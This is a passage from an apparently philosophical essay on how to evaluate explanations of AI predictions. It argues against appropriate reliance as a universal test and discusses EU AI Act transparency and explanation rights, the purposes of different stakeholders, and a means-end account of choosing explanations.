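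Australia's system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, for example, treated annual income as if people earned it evenly through the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would treat them as earning $1,000 every fortnight and could wrongly flag the benefits they claimed while out of work as overpaid. Anyone who knew the rule could spot the mistake without seeing the calculation for a particular claimant.

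In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. This dispute is about what institutions owe people. Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right, people will still want explanations to help them contest decisions, and measuring users' reliance won't show whether the explanations do that.

### What European law requires

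The *EU AI Act* has separate provisions for people who use AI systems and people affected by them. Articles 13 and 14 cover users of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it, and they must remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems. Appropriate reliance is a natural test of explanations offered for these purposes.

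Under Article 86, people affected by a decision may ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but not critical infrastructure. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Measuring how often the organisation's staff follow the system's predictions would not show whether an explanation does this.

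Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Provision | Systems covered | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles 13 and 14** | Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
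| **Articles 13 and 14** | AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| **Article 86** | Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it. The right exists only if the system is high-risk, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts many high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that refuses an applicant today could argue that Article 86 doesn't require it to give her an explanation, and the text is unclear about whether the bank would be right.

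### Engineers, regulators and scientists

Other people want explanations for purposes that don't involve a particular decision. An engineer may be looking for a fault that affects thousands of predictions. Orgad and colleagues observe that policymakers need summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance, whereas clinicians need to know which features mattered in the case before them.

A scientist may care more about the subject matter than about the model. Suppose a model can predict heart disease from photographs of the retina, and a scientist studies its predictions for patients whose medical histories are already known. The scientist has no decision to make about these patients, but wants an explanation that reveals what in the retina carries information about the heart.

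Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about explanations of predictions. A defender can restrict it to users who have a prediction about one case and must decide what to do, much as Fok and Weld restrict their own thesis. The restriction is reasonable and covers most of the experiments on reliance. With it, however, the argument no longer applies to applicants, engineers or scientists, and for the remaining users it depends on premise 3.

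### New answers and lasting lessons

Explanations can help people get information from a case and reach an answer that neither they nor the AI had proposed. Premise 3 leaves out this possibility because it includes only two useful responses to a prediction, following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe drug A, and an AI recommends drug B, explaining that drug A could damage the patient's weak kidneys. The doctor had overlooked the kidney problem, but knows that the patient once had an allergic reaction to drug B that isn't in the records. The doctor prescribes drug C, which is safe. The usual measures of reliance count this as correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation, and they would give the same result if the doctor had ignored the explanation and prescribed drug A.

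The doctor relied on the explanation in the everyday sense of the word, but the criterion is about relying on predictions. If a defender of the criterion counts any use of helpful information as reliance, then the farmer also relies on the explanation when she repairs her refrigeration. Appropriate reliance would then mean little more than making good use of what one has learned.

When a task has only two possible answers, premise 3 is true in one sense, because every improvement in accuracy involves following more right predictions or rejecting more wrong ones. This holds even if the person ignored the prediction and looked at the case more carefully. But a single score for outcome-graded reliance on such tasks is just decision accuracy, so where the argument works best, its conclusion adds nothing to the rule that explanations should improve decisions.

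Explanations can also teach people to do the task themselves. Suppose the person in the hundred-case example always follows the AI but reads its explanations. After a few months, they can solve 10 of the cases that the AI gets right and they used to get wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Score with the AI, always following it** | 80 | 80 |
| **Score without the AI** | 70 | 80 |
| **Disagreements between person and AI** | 30 | 20 |

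The person behaves the same way with the AI as before, so measuring their reliance or the quality of their decisions wouldn't reveal any benefit. They would benefit when the AI was unavailable, and a researcher could detect this only by asking them to work alone.

Whether people learn from AI seems to depend on how it helps them. Zhu, Lu and Ding cite one study in which people did worse without AI after having unrestricted access to it, and another in which students learned well from a structured AI tutor. A third study tested decision support designed to improve both decisions and learning, and learning improved less consistently. These studies tested several forms of AI assistance, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of predictions.

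Orgad and colleagues mention a more direct example from chess. In 2025 Schut and colleagues identified new chess concepts in a model's internal workings and found that human players could learn them. A club player who learned a similar concept from commentary on an engine's move could use it in games where no engine is allowed.

### A test for each purpose

Buchholz's account keeps premise 1 and drops the assumption that all explanations have the same purpose. It takes its basic principle from a branch of philosophy called means-end epistemology. Given something that a person wants to know or understand, they ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further that end. Applied to AI, this requires researchers to answer four questions:

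- What should the explanation be about? (*topic*)
- Who is it for? (*stakeholder*)
- Why do they want it? (*goal*)
- How will it be produced? (*instrument*)

The first three answers determine which instruments are suitable. A loan applicant with no technical training who wants to know why the bank refused her has little use for a detailed account of the model's calculations. An applicant who is curious about machine learning might want both that account and the reason for the refusal, so knowing who will receive an explanation isn't enough to choose one.

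One goal can also be a means to another. Buchholz suggests working backwards from the final goal. If an applicant wants to get a loan next year, she needs to know which changes would alter the bank's decision, so a suitable explanation would be a counterfactual about things she can control.

Each goal also suggests a way to test an explanation. Possible tests for a lending model include:

| Who wants the explanation | What for | A possible test |
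|---|---|---|
| **Loan officer** | To decide on an application | Do officers make better decisions with it? |
| **Rejected applicant** | To contest a mistake | Do more wrongly refused applicants win appeals, without many more hopeless appeals? |
| **Rejected applicant** | To get a loan later | Do people who act on it get loans? |
| **Engineer** | To repair the model | Do engineers find and fix faults that researchers have planted? |
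| **Regulator** | To enforce the law | Can regulators tell lawful models from unlawful ones? |

The second test counts hopeless appeals for the same reason that tests of error detection count false alarms. An explanation that persuaded every rejected applicant to appeal would help those with good cases, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which cases were good.

On this account, reliance matters for the loan officer but not in the other four rows, so it can't be a general standard. Even for the officer, following the right predictions is a means to better decisions, the purpose stated in premise 2. Measuring reliance can show why an explanation didn't improve decisions, as when people understand it but still follow the wrong predictions. But if decisions improved in some other way, poor reliance doesn't show that the explanation failed.

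A standard that changes with the purpose is easier to abuse. Researchers whose explanation didn't improve decisions could say afterwards that they had meant it to teach people or satisfy users' curiosity. With enough purposes to choose from, almost any explanation will pass some test by chance. Buchholz argues that nobody can judge whether a method is suitable unless someone has specified the goal in advance and in enough detail. Buchholz criticised the EU's data-protection law and the draft AI Act for requiring transparency without specifying its goal in this way.

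### How people judge explanations

There is some psychological evidence that people's own standards for an explanation shift with their purpose. In one experiment, psychologists told 412 people about invented organisms and objects. One was a microorganism called a glenta, which rises to the surface of the ocean. Participants rated one of several explanations for this:

- it is a glenta (category);
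- it has special receptors that respond to light (mechanism);
- rising helps it replenish its oxygen (function).

Some participants also had to predict whether other things would share the feature. Depending on their group, they knew each new thing's category, the mechanism behind its features or the function those features served. People rated each kind of explanation more highly when it matched the information they would use for their predictions. Everyone had read the same facts about the organisms, so differences in knowledge can't explain the result.

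The effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for the main differences between explanations. Whatever their task, people generally preferred mechanisms and functions to categories. A second experiment, in which 496 people imagined themselves as museum assistants, found the same effect for mechanisms and functions but no clear effect for categories.

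These results fit the means-end account as a description of how people judge explanations, though purpose seems to change their preferences only slightly. The participants rated the explanations, but the researchers didn't test whether the higher-rated ones improved anyone's predictions. In several of the experiments on AI, people gave high ratings to explanations that didn't help them. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for the tests in the table, but someone who collects them should at least ask people who have the relevant purpose, because loan officers may like an explanation that rejected applicants would find useless.

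### When purposes conflict

The means-end account gives no way to decide whose purpose should come first. Suppose a bank can send rejected applicants either a letter stating the income figure it used or one with a polite paragraph about responsible lending. The bank's managers want fewer appeals, which the polite letter would achieve. Anne, a rejected applicant, wants to find mistakes, and only the letter with the figure would let her see that two digits are swapped.

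Each letter is the right choice for someone's goal. Buchholz's principle covers what it is rational to do given a goal, but not which goals are fair. Vredenburgh does address fairness, arguing that Anne's interest in correcting mistakes is weighty enough to limit what the bank may do. Anyone testing the letters has to decide whose goal to measure before collecting data, because which letter does better would depend on whether they count appeals or corrected mistakes.
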